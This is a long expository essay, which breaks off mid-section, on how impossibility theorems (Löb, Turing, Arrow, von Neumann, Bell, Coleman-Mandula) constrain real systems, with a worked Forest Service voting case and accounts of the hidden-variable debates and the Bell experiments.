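# When impossibility theorems about idealized agents constrain real AI systems

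## What an impossibility theorem says, and what it is made of

An impossibility theorem, or no-go theorem, is a proof that a stated goal is out of reach if certain assumptions all hold. Physics and economics have famous ones, and so does mathematical logic, where some of them concern reasoning itself. The best-known source of trouble is Löb's theorem of 1955, because of which an agent that acts only on proofs seems unable to approve a successor that reasons as strongly as it does. (A successor is an agent that another agent builds, or the later version of an agent that has changed itself.)

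The agents in such theorems are mathematical idealizations. Real AI systems are mostly neural networks trained on data, and some edit their own code. A proof that an ideal reasoner cannot certify its own reasoning may or may not limit a trained network or a self-editing program. An impossibility theorem *transfers* to a real system when it limits what that system can do or what its builders can guarantee.

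An impossibility theorem can constrain a real system even when the system doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop. The proof assumes unlimited memory, which no computer has. A computer with finite memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so in principle one could find out by waiting. But a single kilobyte has roughly 10^2466 possible states, so the wait could be far too long in practice.

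The agents in these theorems differ from real systems in two ways. They have more resources, such as unlimited time, and they obey a stricter standard, such as accepting nothing without proof. If the standard creates the obstacle, a builder who will settle for strong evidence may never run into it. The other quick answer, that a limit on an ideal reasoner must also limit every real one because the ideal reasoner is better, overlooks this difference in standards.

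### Proofs, and agents that act on them

A *formal theory* is a set of starting statements, called axioms, and rules of inference whose proofs a machine can check. The rules derive new statements from earlier ones using only their form, not their meaning. A *proof* is a finite list of statements in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and the last line is a theorem of the theory. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, a short list of axioms about the whole numbers. Finding a proof in it can take centuries, but checking one is routine.

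A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves everything and its proofs are worthless as evidence. A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true. A sound theory is always consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, adding to arithmetic a false axiom that the other axioms are too weak to refute gives a consistent theory with false theorems. The difference matters to anyone who acts on proofs. If an engineer proves in a merely consistent theory that a bridge will hold, the proof guarantees only that the theory does not also prove that the bridge will fall.

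An *idealization* is an assumption that its users know to be false of the real system: unlimited time, infinite size, perfect accuracy.

A formal agent takes an action only after proving, within its theory, that the action meets some criterion. A trained system has no axioms to inspect. It is a very large collection of numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples or earn a high reward, and it acts on the patterns it has picked up that way. Its builders check it by running tests, and they have to extrapolate to any case they haven't tried. A proof covers every case that its statement mentions, provided the axioms are true.

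The contrast applies more cleanly to ways of justifying an action than to whole machines. A trained network can write proofs for a checker to verify. A program that edits its own code can require a proof before each edit, or it can keep whichever edits score better on a benchmark. So a theorem about proof may apply to one component of a system and not to another.

### The five parts of an impossibility theorem

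Physicists have long misjudged such theorems. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, notes that mathematicians seldom disagree about what a theorem implies, yet physicists and philosophers argued for some eighty years over whether John von Neumann's 1932 theorem about quantum mechanics was decisive or foolish. Dardashti argues that this happened because a no-go theorem in physics has more parts than people usually notice.

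An impossibility theorem has at least four parts. The goal, G, is stated precisely within a framework, F, which may be pure mathematics, an established physical theory or a model built for the purpose. P (for "physical") is the set of assumptions about the system made within that framework. The mathematics, M, includes the structures that represent those assumptions and the tools, approximations and logic used in the derivation. Some theorems also involve a set of background facts, B, that the derivation doesn't use but that any way of reaching the goal would violate. In John Bell's theorem on hidden variables, for example, one can write down the kind of theory Bell considered, but its predictions disagree with the confirmed predictions of quantum mechanics, which are the background facts.

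Under Dardashti's definition, a no-go result exists exactly when a consequence of P, represented by M within F, contradicts either G or B. The borders between these parts are vague, and Dardashti concedes that P and M in particular are hard to separate. Distinguishing the parts is useful in practice because a researcher can usually change one while keeping most of the others, even if the change then forces adjustments elsewhere.

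Everything else follows from the fact that the result is a contradiction. A contradiction among five parts shows that they cannot all stand:

not-G or not-P or not-B or not-F or not-M.

Dardashti intends this line as a summary of the options open to a researcher rather than a strict logical formula. The proof establishes that at least one of the options is right, but not which one. People usually choose not-G or reject one of the physical assumptions. Not-G is appealing because the goal is the one thing nobody has achieved yet, while the other parts look like settled science. Either choice is a judgement about how well supported each part is, and the theorem can't settle that.

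One way out is to give up the goal. People want the same goal for different reasons, and how much a theorem matters to them depends on the reason. Dardashti lists four: an unexplained observation, a metaphysical conviction, the past success of similar projects, and convenience in calculation. A theorem that rules out a goal G also does not by itself rule out a weaker goal G′ that G implies. For example, even if no agent can prove that all its future decisions will be correct, it may still be possible to build one that seldom decides badly.

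Some assumptions are much better supported than others. Some, like the conservation of energy, belong to well-confirmed theories, while others are there only because the derivation needs them. An assumption may also be two assumptions joined by "and", in which case dropping one of them is enough to avoid the theorem. Dardashti warns, however, that another theorem may rule out the weaker assumption that remains.

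Denying a framework is a stranger move, because a framework cannot be impossible. A researcher can instead ask whether the result also holds in a different framework. It may not, even if the two frameworks are formulations of the same physical theory, unless they are equivalent in the relevant respect.

The mathematics is the part of an impossibility theorem that people most often overlook. In 1981 Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that physicists cannot simulate certain particles, including neutrinos, on a lattice, the grid of points used for such calculations. About a decade later David Kaplan and Yigal Shamir got around the result by giving the lattice an extra dimension. Supersymmetry, a theory of particle symmetries, avoids an earlier prohibition through a similar change of mathematical language.

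Dardashti draws five lessons from all this:

1. No-go theorems have a more complex structure than people usually state. Discussion tends to mention the goal and the physical assumptions and to leave out the framework and the mathematics.
2. The theorem itself does not settle which part to give up.
3. It therefore has no unique implication. Two researchers can accept the same proof, rank its parts differently and come to different conclusions without either making a mistake.
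4. The mathematical structure deserves more attention than it gets. Experiments can support a goal or a physical assumption directly. About a mathematical structure they can show at most that it is insufficient, which leaves every more general structure untouched, and since nobody can say where the space of possible structures ends, nobody can search all of it.
5. No-go theorems are, at first, best understood as "go" theorems: they lay out routes for a researcher to explore.

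The words "at first" matter in the fifth lesson because nobody knows in advance what trying other mathematics will show. If researchers try it and meet new no-go theorems, or consequences they cannot accept, the original theorem becomes stronger evidence that the goal is impossible. If they find a structure that works, the theorem no longer rules out the goal.

The logical core of Dardashti's analysis is hard to dispute, but it provides little guidance because it applies to every no-go theorem, including those with no assumption left that could sensibly be relaxed. Dardashti supports it with a series of theorems that physicists later circumvented. These examples are persuasive but selected, so they don't show how often such theorems hold up, which someone deciding whether to abandon a project would want to know. The analysis is best used as an inventory of assumptions for a builder to examine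 case by case.

In physics, a theorem's assumptions describe nature, and physicists can only find out whether they are true. Many assumptions about an AI system instead describe its design. "The agent acts only on proofs" is true of a machine if somebody builds it that way, so its builders can make the assumption false by changing the design, though the change may have drawbacks. The logic is harder to classify. When an agent reasons in a formal theory, the logic is part of the machine as well as a tool the mathematician uses, so the distinction between P and M, already vague in physics, nearly disappears.

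### Arrow's theorem in a national forest

A land-use decision illustrates the parts of an impossibility theorem. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch, 2023) takes the example from *An application of social choice theory to U.S.D.A. forest service decision making* (Martin, Shields and colleagues, 1996). In the mid-1990s the US Forest Service had to plan land use in parts of the Shoshone National Forest, in Wyoming, for a proposed oil and gas lease. In earlier decades it would have decided alone, but new legal rules and public scrutiny obliged it to involve an oil company, local industries and government bodies, which disagreed about which of several plans was best. The Forest Service needed a fair way to turn their preferences into a decision.

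Majority voting shows why this is hard. Suppose a conservation group, a county and an oil company are choosing between no leasing, limited leasing and full leasing. The conservation group ranks the plans in that order. The county prefers limited leasing, then full, then none. The oil company prefers full leasing, then none, because it expects to lose money on a limited field. In pairwise votes, no leasing beats limited, limited beats full, and full beats none, each by two votes to one. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, a paradox the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

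The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the defect is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions on a procedure for turning individual rankings into a collective one:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering*: its output is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
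- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no individual whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the collective ranking orders two options depends, as far as preferences go, only on how individuals order those two.

Arrow's theorem is that with at least three options and at least two voters, no procedure meets all five conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the same numbers. Freeborn and colleagues reverse them to at least three voters and two alternatives. That version is false because with only two options a circle cannot arise, and simple majority voting among three people meets every condition. The error does not affect their argument, since the Forest Service was considering several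 plans.

The Forest Service went ahead with participatory planning, although Arrow's theorem, read as a prohibition, would mean that it could not decide fairly what to do with the land. Freeborn and colleagues compare the theorem's assumptions to the dials of a combination lock. Arrow proved that one setting does not open the lock, which leaves other settings to try.

They first relax unrestricted domain, arguing that the process of preparing an impact statement, which environmental law required of the Forest Service, always puts the alternatives in a natural order. Such an order helps if preferences are *single-peaked* along it, meaning that each voter has a favourite point and likes plans less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, majority voting always yields a proper ranking, with the median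 voter's favourite on top. If the number of voters is even, the Forest Service can count its own vote twice.

This escape is real, but it requires more than Freeborn and colleagues provide. Even when the plans have an order, people's preferences may not follow it. The three plans above have an obvious order by acreage, but the oil company's ranking is not single-peaked along it, because it puts the middle plan last. That one voter is enough to bring back the circle. Whether the escape was open in the Shoshone depended on what the parties there actually wanted.

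One can also give up independence and use the Borda count, in which each voter's ranking awards points by position, but voters can then gain by misreporting their rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with four options and three voters, where first place earns four points and last place one. One voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter dishonestly moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 and A wins. Freeborn and colleagues think this kind of manipulation is easier to detect when the plans have a natural order and everyone is about equally well informed, which is plausible for a small working group and much less so for a large electorate.

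Loosening the social ordering condition helps less. If strict collective preferences must still be transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) but ties need not be, some procedures do meet Arrow's other conditions. But Allan Gibbard showed that each of them creates an oligarchy, a group of voters who decide the collective ranking of two options when they all strictly prefer the same one, and who can each veto a ranking that goes against their own strict preference. The group can include every voter, but then a single objector is enough to leave two options tied.

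The most instructive change is to the form of the input. Arrow's framework lets people submit only rankings. If they instead grade each option, from excellent down to terrible, and the collective ranking follows the median grade, the procedure satisfies all five conditions, rewritten for grades, when the number of voters is odd and at least three. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed this escape in 2007, and Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that the theorem had left the possibility out. The restriction lay in the mathematical representation of what a voter can express, which is where Dardashti's fourth lesson suggests looking, so removing it weakened no democratic principle. But if voters may differ widely in what they count as "good", their grades carry no more information than rankings do, and an impossibility closely related to Arrow's applies.

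### Prohibition or guide

Freeborn and colleagues use the example to separate two ways of reading a no-go theorem. The "what-not" reading treats the theorem as a prohibition and focuses on the goal it excludes. The "how-to" reading treats it as a guide to building, valuable because it makes the assumptions explicit and shows which changes would help. Neither reading casts doubt on the proof. The history of social choice theory favours the how-to reading, since economists mostly responded to Arrow's theorem by working out which conditions to relax, and giving up on fair procedures was the least popular response.

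They also distinguish the formal goal that a theorem excludes from the practical purpose behind it. Arrow's formal goal is a function that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting all five conditions. The Forest Service wanted a plan it could carry out without endless challenges, so it needed stakeholders to see the process as fair and transparent. Such a process might not need to rank all the plans, or even to produce a decision in every conceivable case. Freeborn and colleagues conclude that achieving the formal goal of a no-go theorem is often neither necessary nor sufficient for the practical purpose.

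They illustrate "not necessary" by pointing out that participatory planning went ahead and, they say, led to more sustainable plans, meaning plans that are easier to keep carrying out. The later history of the Shoshone is a better illustration of "not sufficient". What appears to be the same leasing decision reached a federal appeals court, and Circuit Judge Sentelle's 1999 opinion in *Wyoming Outdoor Council v. United States Forest Service* recounts the history. A working group that included industry, environmental groups, local governments and other agencies helped examine the question. The Forest Service published a range of alternatives in 1992 and opened 950,000 acres to leasing in 1995. The Wyoming Outdoor Council, which had belonged to the working group, appealed within the agency and lost. It then sued and lost again, partly because its environmental claim came before any lease existed.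 Conservation groups then sued over grizzly bear habitat, and the government withdrew three leases, according to *Threat to Key Grizzly Bear Habitat Averted*, an account by Earthjustice, which represented those groups.

These disputes were about environmental review and endangered species, not circular majorities. A procedure that satisfied all of Arrow's conditions would probably have ended up in the same courts. Getting around an impossibility theorem removes only one of the obstacles to a goal.

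The guide reading also has limits. It is too easy to adopt as a general attitude, because every theorem has assumptions and someone can always propose changing one. Freeborn and colleagues do not apply it everywhere. Their main subject is Haag's theorem, which exposes a logical fault in a standard method for calculating how particles scatter, and they argue that it guides physicists towards sounder versions of the method. They contrast it with Bell's theorem, which rules out explaining quantum measurements by local hidden properties of the particles. A rival to quantum mechanics has to reproduce the probabilities that quantum mechanics predicts, and Bell proved that theories based on local hidden properties cannot. The prohibition reading is right in this case because the formal goal is so close to the practical purpose that a builder has almost no way to achieve the purpose without meeting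 the goal.

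## An assumption stronger than the goal required: von Neumann, Bell and hidden variables

Von Neumann published a proof against hidden variables in 1932, and for some thirty years many physicists believed it had ruled them out. Bell later proved another theorem against them. Both proofs are valid, but von Neumann's excludes far less than people thought, because he imposed a condition on hidden-variable theories that they didn't need to meet.

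### What hidden variables were meant to do

Quantum mechanics mostly predicts probabilities. If a physicist prepares a thousand atoms in the same way and measures the same property of each, the results vary, and the theory gives only their proportions. The laws of gases are also statistical, because nobody can follow the individual molecules, although in classical physics each has a definite position and speed. A hidden-variable theory explains quantum chance in the same way. It proposes that atoms that look identically prepared differ in some further respect, the hidden variable, which fixes each result in advance. Quantum mechanics would still be correct, as the statistics of a more detailed theory.

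No theorem can rule out hidden variables in general. Mermin (1993) points out in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* that quantum mechanics doesn't describe what happens in individual systems, so the claim that hidden values exist doesn't by itself conflict with any data. An impossibility theorem has to assume something about how the values behave, and a defender of hidden variables can question that assumption.

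### Von Neumann's four assumptions

Von Neumann distinguished physical quantities, such as energy, from the operators that represent them in the mathematics. An operator is, roughly, a square table of numbers, and a measurement of the quantity can yield only certain numbers calculated from the table, its eigenvalues. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, set out his four assumptions under his own labels:

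- *A′*: every quantity has an average in any large collection of systems, and a quantity that is never negative has an average that is never negative.
- *B′*: averages add. The average of R + S is the average of R plus the average of S, even if nobody can measure R and S together.
- *I*: each quantity corresponds to exactly one operator and each operator to one quantity, and a function of the quantity, such as its square, corresponds to the same function of the operator.
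- *II*: the sum of two quantities corresponds to the sum of their operators, again whether or not anyone can measure the two together.

From these von Neumann derived the standard quantum formula for averages:

average of R = Tr(UR).

The R on the right is the operator for the quantity, U is an operator that describes the whole collection, and Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

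*Hidden Variables* (Golub and Lamoreaux, 2024) goes through the rest of the proof step by step. If hidden variables fixed every result, one could in principle sort the systems into groups within which every quantity had a single value. Von Neumann called such groups dispersion-free. In a dispersion-free group, each of the simplest yes-or-no quantities, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, must average exactly 0 or exactly 1. But one can turn any of these quantities gradually into any other, and by the formula the average then changes gradually too. It cannot jump from 0 to 1, so the averages are either all 0 or all 1. Neither is possible, because in a complete set of mutually exclusive questions exactly one has the answer yes. If the four assumptions hold for dispersion-free groups, then, such groups do not exist.

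### The step that fails

B′ is harmless for two quantities that one can measure together, since one can add the two results each time. For other pairs, measuring the sum takes a separate experiment. Von Neumann's example was the energy of an electron in an atom, which has one part that depends on momentum and another that depends on position. Nobody can measure momentum and position together exactly, so physicists find the energy from the frequency of the light that the atom emits. The average energy still equals the sum of the averages of its two parts, which is a peculiar fact about the collections that quantum states describe.

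Von Neumann assumed that B′ also holds for the hypothetical dispersion-free groups. In such a group every quantity has only one value, so its average is that value. B′ therefore requires that, in every individual system, the hidden value of a sum of quantities equal the sum of their hidden values.

Electron spin shows how strong this requirement is. In suitable units, measuring spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. Let X be the spin along one axis and Y the spin along an axis at right angles to it. X + Y is √2 times the spin along the direction halfway between them, so measuring it directly gives +√2 or −√2. But adding a hidden value of +1 or −1 for X to one of +1 or −1 for Y gives −2, 0 or 2, never +√2 or −√2, so no choice of hidden values can satisfy B′.

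The averages still agree. Suppose a physicist prepares electrons for which X is always +1. Y is then +1 for half of them and −1 for the rest, so it averages 0, and the two averages add up to 1. A direct measurement of X + Y gives +√2 about 85% of the time and −√2 about 15% of the time, which also averages 1. A hidden-variable theory has to reproduce these averages, but it doesn't have to give each electron a value of X + Y that equals its value of X plus its value of Y. Requiring that would guarantee the averages, as Mermin notes, but the averages can hold without it.

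Bell proved the point by constructing a hidden-variable model for a single spin. In Mermin's slightly simpler version, one arrow points in the direction in which the physicist prepared the spin. The hidden variable is a second arrow of the same length, which points in a random direction for each electron. Measuring spin along some axis gives +1 if the sum of the two arrows points less than 90 degrees away from that axis and −1 if it points more than 90 degrees away, so the hidden variable fixes every result in advance. For the electrons just described, this rule gives +1 for X every time, +1 for Y half the time, and +1 along the halfway direction about 85% of the time, exactly as quantum mechanics predicts.

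### Hermann, Bohm and Bell

The German philosopher and physicist Grete Hermann published the objection in 1935. She wrote that the addition rule holds for a collection of systems described by a quantum state, but that this does not show it also holds for a subset picked out by some new feature. Anyone who assumes that no such feature could matter is already assuming what von Neumann set out to prove.

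Hermann had already sent an earlier version to leading physicists in 1933. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, reports that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, replying for Niels Bohr, readily conceded that the mathematics alone could not rule out a deterministic extension of quantum mechanics, though he thought there were strong physical reasons against one. Hermann's published criticism had little effect, and physicists kept citing von Neumann's proof.

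In 1952 David Bohm completed a hidden-variable theory that Louis de Broglie had begun in 1927. In Bohm's theory, a particle always has a definite position, a wave guides its motion, and every experiment has the same predicted results as in quantum mechanics. A measurement often does not reveal the value a property had beforehand. In one of Bohm's examples, a particle sits motionless in a box, yet measuring its momentum gives one of two equal and opposite nonzero values, because the measurement changes the wave. According to *Alain Aspect's experiments on Bell's theorem* (2022), nobody could say how von Neumann's proof and Bohm's counterexample could both be correct.

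Bell, who did not know of Hermann's work, worked out the answer in the early 1960s. His paper sat in a drawer at the journal's offices for more than a year and was not published until 1966. By then his more famous theorem, which he proved later, had been in print for two years.

In the same paper, Bell dropped the excessive demand and kept the addition rule only for quantities that one can measure together. He still found that no assignment of hidden values works once a system is slightly more complicated than a single spin. Mermin has a short proof of this result for a pair of spins. He arranges nine quantities, each with the value +1 or −1, in a three-by-three grid, so that one can measure the three in any row or column together. According to quantum mechanics, the three values multiply to +1 in every row and in the first two columns, but to −1 in the last column. Multiplying all nine values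 gives +1 by rows but −1 by columns, so the nine values cannot all exist in advance.

Bell immediately questioned an assumption of this proof too. Each quantity belongs to both a row and a column, and the proof assumes that it has the same value whether the experimenter measures it with the rest of its row or the rest of its column. But the two sets need different apparatus, and the result might depend on the apparatus, as it does in Bohm's theory.

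### What did von Neumann prove?

Bell later called von Neumann's proof "not merely false but foolish". Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, argues that Bell misread it. If X and Y can't be measured together, "X + Y" has no meaning until it is defined. Bub reads B′ as defining X + Y as the quantity whose average is always the sum of the averages of X and Y, and a definition can't be a false assumption. In Bell's spin model, the quantity defined this way takes the values −2, 0 and 2, so the operator with the values ±√2 does not represent it, and assumption II fails. On this view, von Neumann excluded only hidden-variable theories that keep the quantum link between quantities and operators, and Bohm's theory does not keep that link.

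Dieks agrees, and adds that von Neumann never claimed to have excluded every kind of hidden variable. Von Neumann wrote that it would be an exaggeration to declare causality finished, and that quantum mechanics might even be false. But he also wrote that there was at present "no reason and no excuse" for talking about causality in nature.

Mermin and Schack reply that assumption II could equally well be the definition, so that X + Y is the quantity whose operator is the sum of the two operators. Von Neumann himself forms sums this way in his derivation before applying B′ to them. Under this definition, B′ is a substantive claim about averages, and it can fail for the hidden states without changing anything in ordinary quantum mechanics.

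The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both accept the mathematics and agree that B′ and II cannot both hold for dispersion-free states. If one is treated as the definition, the other is judged to be at fault. In Dardashti's terms, the same fault can be seen as either a false physical assumption or an unsuitable piece of mathematics.

Von Neumann's conclusion is harder to defend than his proof. He wrote that hidden variables could never reproduce the established results of quantum mechanics, but Bohm's hidden-variable theory does. Even Golub and Lamoreaux, who want to rehabilitate von Neumann, accept that Bohm's theory may be a counterexample. They blame part of the confusion on the English translation, which rendered *prüfen*, "to examine", as "prove". The translation can't explain all of it, since Hermann, who raised the objection first, presumably read the German.

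Von Neumann also promoted the view that a theory such as Peano arithmetic can never prove its own consistency. Artemov (2026) argues in *Provability of Consistency* that von Neumann made a similar mistake by relying on a formal version of consistency stronger than the original idea.

### Bell's bound

In Bohm's theory, an event in one place can instantly change the hidden variables of a distant particle. Bell wondered whether every theory that matched quantum mechanics would have to share this odd feature, and in 1964 he proved that it would.

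A source sends one particle to Alice and another to Bob, in distant laboratories. Alice's result is a₀ or a₁, depending on which of two measurements she chooses, and Bob's is likewise b₀ or b₁. Every result is either +1 or −1. In *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, Del Santo and Gisin (2026) identify two assumptions. *Locality* means that each result depends only on the measurement made there and on hidden variables from the particles' common past. *Freedom of choice* means that the choices of measurement are statistically independent of those hidden variables.

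Suppose that the hidden variables fix all four possible results for each pair of particles, and consider this combination:

S = a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ − a₁b₁ = a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁).

If b₀ and b₁ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. Either way, S is 2 or −2 for every pair, so its average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. The bound also holds if the hidden variables fix only probabilities, because one can treat the remaining local randomness as additional hidden variables.

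Alice and Bob learn only one of the four products in any one run. But if they choose their measurements freely, the runs for each combination are a fair sample of all the pairs, so they can estimate the four averages separately and combine them.

Quantum mechanics predicts a larger value. Physicists can prepare two spins in a joint state, the singlet, for which the average product of the results is −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two measurement directions. Suppose Alice's two directions are at right angles and Bob's lie along the diagonals between them. With a suitable choice of which way Bob's point, three of the averages are 1/√2 and the fourth is −1/√2. Then S = 4/√2 = 2√2, about 2.83.

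Bell's derivation, like von Neumann's, combines quantities that nobody can measure together. But Bell adds averages from four separate experiments, without requiring that a further measurement yield the sum of the quantities directly. His assumptions also do not involve operators, so a defender of hidden variables cannot avoid his conclusion by representing physical quantities differently.

### The experiments of 2015 and the exits that remain

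Experiments had violated Bell's bound for decades, including a well-known one by Alain Aspect and colleagues in 1982, but each needed an extra assumption. In some, a signal could have carried one side's choice of measurement to the other in time to affect the result there (the locality loophole). In others, the detectors missed so many particles that the ones they caught might have been unrepresentative (the detection loophole).

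In Delft, Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015) closed both loopholes at once in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*. They used electron spins in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart, which left about 4 millionths of a second to choose a measurement and record its result before light could cross between them. A third station signalled whenever a pair was ready, so they didn't have to discard any trials afterwards. In 220 hours they completed 245 trials and found S = 2.42, with a standard error of 0.20. The chance of such a large violation under any local theory was at most 3.9%, which is fairly weak evidence on its own.

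Two experiments with photons followed within three months, and the first signs of a violation with rubidium atoms came before the end of the year, according to *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016). The photon experiments used a related inequality that counts missed particles instead of ignoring them. Quantum mechanics can violate it only if the detectors catch more than two thirds of the photons. In Vienna, Giustina, Versteegh and colleagues placed their stations about 58 metres apart and caught 76% to 79% of the photons (*Significant-loophole-free test of Bell's theorem with entangled photons*, 2015). They calculated that a local theory would produce their result with a probability of at most 3.74 × 10⁻³¹. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Shalm, Meyer-Scott and colleagues found the corresponding probability to be 5.9 × 10⁻⁹, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁷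 after allowing for some predictability in the measurement choices (*A strong loophole-free test of local realism*, 2015).

Giustina and colleagues remark that when p-values are this small, an undetected fault in the apparatus is a bigger worry than a chance result. Agreement between very different experiments is therefore more persuasive than how small any one p-value is.

The theorem still leaves several positions open. One can give up locality, as Bohm's theory does, or deny freedom of choice by supposing that something in the distant past arranged both the particles' properties and the experimenters' decisions. Shalm and colleagues accept that no experiment can exclude this, because the pasts of any two random number generators overlap somewhere. But the arrangement would have to be almost complete. Del Santo and Gisin point out that physicists can derive inequalities of this kind even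 if the choices keep only an arbitrarily small degree of independence.

Some physicists adopt the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs, so there is no single pair of results to explain. Others keep quantum mechanics and do without any local explanation of the correlations. People often describe this last option as giving up "realism" while keeping locality. Del Santo and Gisin think this label is misleading because it suggests that the proof relies on an assumption of realism separate from locality.

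### Explaining nature and building a machine

All these positions are about nature. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, asks instead what Bell's theorem implies about what people can build. Suppose an engineer wants a classical machine that reproduces the statistics of a pair of spins in the singlet state. One bit of communication between the machine's two halves is enough, so Bell's theorem does not rule the machine out.

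Cuffaro describes a method that Toner and Bacon published in 2003. The two halves start with the same two random directions, p and q. Alice's half prints −1 if her measurement direction is less than 90 degrees from p, and +1 otherwise. It then sends Bob's half one bit recording whether p and q lie on the same side of the plane perpendicular to her direction. If they do, Bob's half adds p and q as arrows, and if not, it subtracts q from p. It prints +1 if the resulting arrow is less than 90 degrees from Bob's direction, and −1 otherwise. The results match the quantum predictions for every pair of measurement directions.

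The machine breaks no law of classical physics and does not contradict Bell's theorem. The correlation can be seen only after the two lists of results are brought together, which leaves time for the bit to travel more slowly than light. As a theory of nature this would be absurd, because it would require a hidden process that corrected the records before anyone compared them. It is unobjectionable in a machine designed to coordinate its results this way.

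Available resources limit what an engineer can build. Cuffaro imagines a man who shows visitors a sealed box in an airport hangar and says that it contains a quantum computer. If a classical machine would need only modest extra resources, a sceptic can reasonably reply that it would produce the same output. If the resources grow exponentially with the size of the problem, the reply fails, because nobody could plausibly have built such a machine.

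This changes which theorems matter. Daniel Greenberger, Michael Horne and Anton Zeilinger found a three-particle state for which local theories and quantum mechanics predict different results for certain measurements, without any appeal to statistics. Many physicists and philosophers regard their argument as stronger than Bell's. Yet a classical machine can reproduce the measurements it relies on with one bit of communication for three particles, and n − 2 bits for n particles. Reproducing arbitrary measurements on such states probably takes an unbounded number of bits, at least for models of this type, so here the engineer does seem to face a real limit.

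Bell's original bound also applies to a builder whose specification forbids communication. Some proposed methods of quantum cryptography use a Bell test to certify devices that the buyer does not trust. Hensen and colleagues note that such a test must close every loophole, because a dishonest manufacturer could exploit any that remained. If the buyer keeps the two devices from communicating, the one-bit trick no longer works.

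## A mathematical language that was too narrow: symmetry theorems and supersymmetry

Von Neumann stated his excessive condition explicitly, so a careful reader like Hermann could object to it. Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula's 1967 theorem about symmetries is harder to criticize in this way, because the assumption that physicists later dropped was part of the mathematics in which Coleman and Mandula posed the problem, not one of the five conditions the theorem lists.

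### Two kinds of symmetry

In physics, a symmetry is a change that leaves the laws the same. An experiment gives the same results if it is moved ten metres, turned through a right angle, repeated tomorrow or run on a smoothly moving train. These are *spacetime* symmetries, and together they form the Poincaré group of special relativity. *Internal* symmetries turn one type of particle into another without acting on space or time. The strong force, which holds nuclei together, acts almost identically on protons and neutrons, so in 1932 Werner Heisenberg treated them as two states of a single particle, related by an internal symmetry called isospin.

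Physicists describe a continuous symmetry by its *generators*, which are infinitely small transformations. The *commutator* of two generators, AB − BA, is zero when their order doesn't matter. Shifting north and then east ends in the same place as shifting east and then north, so the commutator of these two shifts is zero. Order does matter for rotations about different axes, and the commutator of two generators of rotation about perpendicular axes gives a rotation about the third axis. A set of generators whose commutators all stay within the set is a *Lie algebra*.

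Physicists can always combine an internal symmetry with a spacetime symmetry by having every generator of one commute with every generator of the other. They call this combination trivial. Spacetime symmetry governs mass and spin, so in a trivial combination, particles related by the internal symmetry must have the same mass and spin.

Dardashti gives two reasons why physicists in the 1960s wanted a symmetry that mixed internal symmetries, such as isospin, with those of space and time. One was that the neutron is about 0.1% heavier than the proton, and the masses could differ if isospin did not commute with shifts in space and time. This reason no longer applied once protons and neutrons turned out to consist of different combinations of quarks.

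The other reason was unification. In 1961 Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman used a larger internal symmetry, SU(3), to sort the many newly discovered particles into families. Each family contained particles of different charge but the same spin. Three years later, several physicists merged SU(3) with spin into a symmetry called SU(6), which combined eight particles with two spin states each and ten particles with four each into one family of 56 states. Mandula (2015), in *Coleman-Mandula theorem*, calls SU(6) strikingly successful at grouping particles. But SU(6) treated a particle's spin as separate from its orbital angular momentum, and in relativity only their total is conserved. Physicists therefore looked for a relativistic version.

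### Three theorems in four years

William McGlinn published the first obstacle in 1964. He assumed that the combined algebra contains only the spacetime and internal generators, and that the internal generators commute with rotations and changes of speed. He proved that the internal generators must then also commute with shifts, so the combination is trivial.

The commutator of an internal generator with a shift must point in a direction in spacetime, as the shift does, and the only generators that do so are the shifts. The internal symmetry can therefore at most rescale all shifts by a common factor. McGlinn also assumed that the internal algebra is *semisimple*, as those of isospin and SU(3) are. Such an algebra cannot act by rescaling alone, so the commutator is zero.

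Michel (1965), in *Relations Between Internal Symmetry and Relativistic Invariance*, showed that a much weaker assumption about the commutators is enough to keep all masses in a family equal. He also saw little meaning in directly merging spacetime symmetry, which is exact as far as anyone knows, with the internal symmetries in question, which hold only approximately.

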